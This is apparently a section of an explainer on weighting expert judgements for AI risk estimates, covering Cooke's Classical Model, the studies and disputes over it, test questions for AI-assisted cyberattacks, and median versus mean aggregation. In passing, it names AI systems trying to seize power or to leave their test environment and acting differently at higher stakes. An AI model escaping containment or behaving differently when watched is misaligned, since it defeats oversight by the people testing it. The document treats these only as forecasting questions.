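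Matching superforecasters on these questions wouldn't validate AI's estimates of catastrophic risk, because superforecasters' short-term accuracy hasn't shown whether their own estimates of extinction risk are right. A more relevant test would give language models, cybersecurity experts and superforecasters the same questions about next year's attacks, such as how many ransomware groups will be active and what the median ransom payment will be. Each would answer before the figures came out and without seeing the others' estimates.

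## Should experts with better test scores be given more weight?

Experts with better test scores probably shouldn't be given more weight on most questions about AI risk. This weighting tends to make combined estimates more precise, but researchers haven't clearly shown that it makes them better calibrated. It also requires test questions that resemble the question the experts are advising on. Analysts can write such questions about what AI systems can do, but not about AI catastrophes.

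Performance weighting, as researchers call this practice, is the purpose of Roger Cooke's Classical Model, from which the statistical accuracy score described earlier comes.

### From test scores to weights

An analyst using the Classical Model scores each expert's answers to the test questions for statistical accuracy and for information, which measures how narrow her ranges are. The information score is zero if she spreads her probability evenly over all the plausible answers, and it rises as she concentrates it. The analyst drops everyone whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off and weights each remaining expert in proportion to the product of her two scores.

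Cooke's theory requires a cut-off above zero but doesn't determine how high it should be. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, credits Simon French with the idea of choosing the cut-off that gives the combined estimate the best score on the test questions. Some analysts instead set it low enough to keep every expert.

Suppose three experts each answer ten test questions, and the analyst uses a cut-off of 0.05. The second column shows how many true values fell below each expert's 90% range, in its lower part, in its upper part and above it.

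| Expert | True values | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 80% |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.25 | 0.125 | 20% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 | 2.5 | 0.0045 | 0% |

Hanea and Nane point out that expert A's 0.83 is the highest possible statistical accuracy score with ten questions. Expert C gives the narrowest ranges but gets no weight, and she would get less than 1% of the total even without the cut-off. Statistical accuracy can vary between experts by a factor of thousands, while information usually varies by a factor of a few. For the product of her two scores to match A's, C would need an information score above 250. In 33 studies that Colson and Cooke analysed, the best experts' information scores ranged from 0.25 to 2.74.

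The analyst now asks what percentage of attacks by criminals using a new AI system will get past a company's defences. She spreads each expert's probability evenly within each part of the range, then averages the experts' distributions using the weights. The table compares the result with some simpler methods.

| Source of the estimate | 5% quantile | Median | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 10 | 30 | 60 |
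| Expert B | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Expert C | 80 | 85 | 90 |
| Distributions averaged with performance weights | 10 | 33 | 60 |
| Distributions averaged with equal weights | 13 | 49 | 89 |
| Median of the three experts' figures | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Average of the three experts' figures | 37 | 52 | 70 |

The choice of method could change what the company does. With performance weights, the chance that more than 60% of attacks succeed is 5%. With equal weights it is about 35%, because C's estimate still counts. C's poor test results are a reason to doubt her, but they don't show that she is wrong about this question.

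The last row shows the result of a common shortcut, averaging the experts' figures. The resulting range of 37% to 70% excludes the best guesses of both A and C. It is also much narrower than the range from averaging their distributions, even though the experts disagree widely. Colson and Cooke report that estimates made with this shortcut had statistical accuracy below 0.05 in 18 of the 33 studies. SaferAI's simulations avoid this problem because they use one randomly chosen expert in each run, which amounts to averaging whole distributions with equal weights.

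Weights based on ten questions are also fragile. If two of the true values inside A's ranges had fallen just outside, one above and one below, her statistical accuracy would have been the same as B's, and her weight would have dropped from 80% to about a third.

### Do the weights work on new questions?

*Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) reports that weighting experts by their performance on test questions beat weighting them equally in 76 of 78 studies. But those comparisons used the same questions to set the weights and to test them, which favours performance weighting. Hemming and colleagues also applied the method to predictions about the Great Barrier Reef. They found that it could improve estimates, but concluded that the improvement can't be guaranteed in advance.

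A fairer test uses questions that were not used to set the weights. Analysts rarely learn the answers to the questions that made them consult experts, so researchers usually divide the test questions. Colson and Cooke used about 80% of each study's test questions to set the weights and the rest to test the combined estimate, and repeated this for every possible division. Performance weights had the better combined score (statistical accuracy times information) in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable would occur about one time in 1,000.

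When tested on questions that had not been used to set the weights, performance weights scored on average 1.44 times as high as equal weights. They scored 3.36 times as high when the same questions were used to set and test the weights.

That advantage came from narrower ranges rather than better calibration. Performance weighting doubled the information score, but its statistical accuracy was only about 75% as high as equal weighting's. Multiplying 2 by 0.75 gives 1.5, close to the measured advantage of 1.44. Colson and Cooke consider the loss of accuracy small, because scores such as 0.5 and 0.6 hardly differ, and the gain in information substantial. The trade is reasonable for an engineer who needs a usable range, but less attractive to an official who mainly worries that experts are overconfident.

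The test may also understate the loss of accuracy. In a study with ten questions, only two remain for checking the estimate, which is too few to learn much about calibration. Colson and Cooke note that this affects both methods equally. But it also obscures differences in accuracy, the part of the score on which equal weights did better. When Colson and Cooke used half of the questions for testing, performance weights were ahead in 22 of 33 studies, by a factor of 1.28 on average.

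Weighting helps most when the panel includes a statistically accurate expert. The advantage averaged 1.54 in studies where the best expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.05, and 1.14 in the others. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, report that less than a third of the individual experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate.

### The dispute over the Classical Model

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the weights work on new questions and whether the scoring encourages experts to be honest. To test the weights, he removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in nine of 14 studies. Chance alone would produce at least nine wins about one time in five.

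Cooke replied that this test is biased against performance weighting, because removing a question increases the weight of experts who answered it badly. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin. Suppose Ann always gives heads an 80% chance, Bob always gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. Ann and Bob have done equally well, so they get equal weights and their combined forecast is 50%.

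If the analyst removes one of the tails, Ann seems to have done better on the remaining tosses. When the weights depend on how likely each person thought those results were, Ann gets four times Bob's weight, and the combined forecast for heads rises to 68%. It therefore gives tails, the removed result, only a 32% chance. Removing a head causes the opposite error, so the combined forecast does worse than a 50% forecast on every toss.

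Cooke instead took 13 studies with at least 16 test questions each and divided each study's questions in half. He used each half to set weights for predicting the other, and performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. He calculates a 0.12% chance of a result at least that good if the methods were equal, but this treats each study's two comparisons as independent even though they involve the same experts. On statistical accuracy alone, performance weights were ahead in 13 comparisons, behind in seven and level in six, which could easily be chance.

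Clemen's question about honesty arises because the Classical Model scores an expert's answers as a set. If all ten of an expert's 90% ranges contained the true values, five in the lower part of the range and five in the upper part, her statistical accuracy would be 0.55. If she deliberately set one range far too high, so that the true value fell below it, her score could rise to 0.68, because a calibrated expert should miss about one time in ten. Cooke's theory guarantees that honesty is the best strategy only over a long series of questions, not over ten.

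Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe made a more basic objection, doubting that analysts can measure expertise reliably enough to justify unequal weights. Cooke (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, replied that their evaluation did not use the extensive public data on experts' performance. Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *There is Data, and then there is Data*, answered that only experiments could show whether unequal weights are useful.

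Cooke's data are valuable because they come from real experts working on real problems. But splitting up the test questions shows only whether experts who answer some of them well also tend to answer the others well. The question the analyst actually needs answered is often harder and further from the experts' experience, and they could perform quite differently on it. An experiment could check this by including questions about the more distant future and waiting for the answers.

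### When the test questions come from another subject

Analysts who can't find relevant test questions might use less relevant ones. Hemming, Hanea and Burgman (2021), in *What is a Good Calibration Question?*, examined what happens when many of the test questions are outside the subject of interest. On new questions, weighting experts by their test performance beat weighting them equally on the combined score but not on calibration. Weights based on irrelevant questions performed about as well as weights based on relevant ones.

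The three researchers still recommend equal weights when relevant questions aren't available. They found that experts couldn't adapt their knowledge to very different subjects, and that a combined estimate's score on the questions used to set the weights poorly predicted its performance on new, irrelevant questions.

Test scores may partly reflect a habit of giving narrow ranges, which would explain why irrelevant questions improved the combined score without improving calibration. The baseball fans described earlier were fairly consistent between tasks in how certain they were, even though their overconfidence varied. A test on any subject could identify people with this habit, and giving them more weight would raise the information score on other subjects too, but the test wouldn't show whether they were right to be so certain.

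Another possibility is that even the relevant questions were too few to identify the best-calibrated experts, so irrelevant questions would not do much worse. In either case, the result doesn't show that experts who are well calibrated on one subject will be well calibrated on another.

A 1988 study by Cooke and two colleagues suggests that the relevance of test questions does matter for judging individual experts. Experienced and inexperienced experts did about equally well on general questions, but the experienced ones did much better on questions from their field. Scores on the general questions didn't predict scores on the field questions. This favours the view that good judgement is tied to a domain, although the experienced experts may just have known more about their field.

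### Test questions for AI risk

According to Hanea and Nane, the best test questions are predictions about the same subject as the real question, with answers that arrive soon after the experts respond. Questions about past events in a neighbouring subject are a last resort. Test questions should also have the same format as the real ones, because they see no reason to expect skill at one kind of task to carry over to another. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 questions if the experts have a day or more, instead of the eight to ten in older guidance.

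For an AI-assisted cyberattack, an analyst could try questions like these.

| Link | Possible test question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What will the best score on a particular hacking benchmark be in six months? | One advance can raise many scores at once |
| Use | How many ransomware groups will a security firm count as active next quarter? | The count doesn't reveal how many groups use AI |
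| Failure of defences | What share of a security firm's authorised test attacks will succeed next quarter? | Testers may behave differently from criminals |
| Harm | What will the median insurance claim for a cyberattack be next quarter? | Typical losses are a poor guide to extreme ones |

Only the capability question is close to what a risk analyst wants to know. The others are about ordinary cybercrime, so they test knowledge of attackers, defences and losses but not of how AI will change them. Trials like the one with beginners in a biology laboratory could provide better questions, but they are slow and rare.

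Nobody has observed AI causing a catastrophe, or seen whether an AI system would try to seize power if it could succeed, so there are no suitable questions for testing experts on either. An analyst could ask experts how often the next model will try to leave its test environment, but the model may behave differently when the stakes are much higher.

The Classical Model is also hard to apply to the chance of a catastrophe, because it mainly deals with estimates of amounts and a catastrophe either happens or doesn't. Hanea and Nane explain that a version for such events exists, but analysts have seldom used it, and it needs many more test questions. Experts' good scores on ranges for benchmark results therefore aren't enough to justify giving extra weight to their probability of a catastrophe.

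### How benchmark weights could mislead

Suppose an analyst weights two experts by their scores on test questions about AI benchmarks, giving a machine-learning researcher 90% of the weight and a security engineer 10%. The analyst then asks both for the chance that a company's defences will fail against an AI-assisted attack. The researcher says 10% and the engineer says 50%. The combined estimate is 14% with these weights and 30% with equal weights.

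If the engineer is right, performance weighting makes the estimate worse. With a 90% chance that the capability exists and a 20% chance that someone misuses it, the true chance of a successful attack is 9%. Performance weights give 2.5%, and equal weights give 5.4%. The researcher could be right instead, but her knowledge of benchmarks isn't much evidence of that.

The analyst could reduce this problem by weighting experts separately for each link. Hanea and Nane similarly suggest considering separate panels, each with its own test questions, when a problem covers several disciplines. Four links with 15 test questions each would require 60 questions, and the analyst would still need to weight experts equally on any link without relevant test questions.

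The 2022 forecasting tournament shows how much a few benchmark questions could affect an estimate of extinction risk. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the probabilities that domain experts and superforecasters had given to four AI results. An analyst could weight the two groups by those probabilities, as in the coin example. If she treats the results as independent and multiplies the probabilities, the experts' product is about 65 times the superforecasters', so the experts get more than 98% of the weight.

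These weights would combine the experts' median estimate for AI-caused extinction, 3%, and the superforecasters', 0.38%, into an estimate of almost 3%, compared with 1.7% for equal weights. If the analyst instead treated the four results as a single surprise and used each group's average probability, the experts would get 72% of the weight and the combined estimate would be about 2.3%. Test questions about hydrogen and carbon capture would favour the superforecasters and pull the estimate towards 0.38%. The analyst could therefore change the result substantially by choosing different test questions or assuming a different relationship between them.

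### The gain from taking the median

Combining forecasts can improve accuracy even when nobody knows which forecasters are most accurate. In the tournament, the median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. If individual accuracy follows a bell curve, that is like moving from the middle of the group to about the 84th percentile. The gain from taking the median was over five times the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants, which was only 0.18 standard deviations.

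Hemming, Hanea and colleagues' 2020 paper suggests that small groups of five to 12 typically produce better judgements, with diminishing returns beyond that. It also notes that age, experience and peers' opinions rarely identify the person who will outperform the group.

The median is useful when a few people give careless or extreme answers, but it can hide serious disagreement about rare events. Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 5% and 25%. The median is 0.5%, while the average is about 6.2%. If the expert at 25% changed her estimate to 90%, the median would stay the same.

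The tournament's gain came from questions with known answers, so it can't show whether 0.5% or 6.2% is the better estimate. An analyst advising on such a risk should report both figures and the five individual estimates, because an official might reasonably take more precautions against a 6% risk than against a 0.5% risk.
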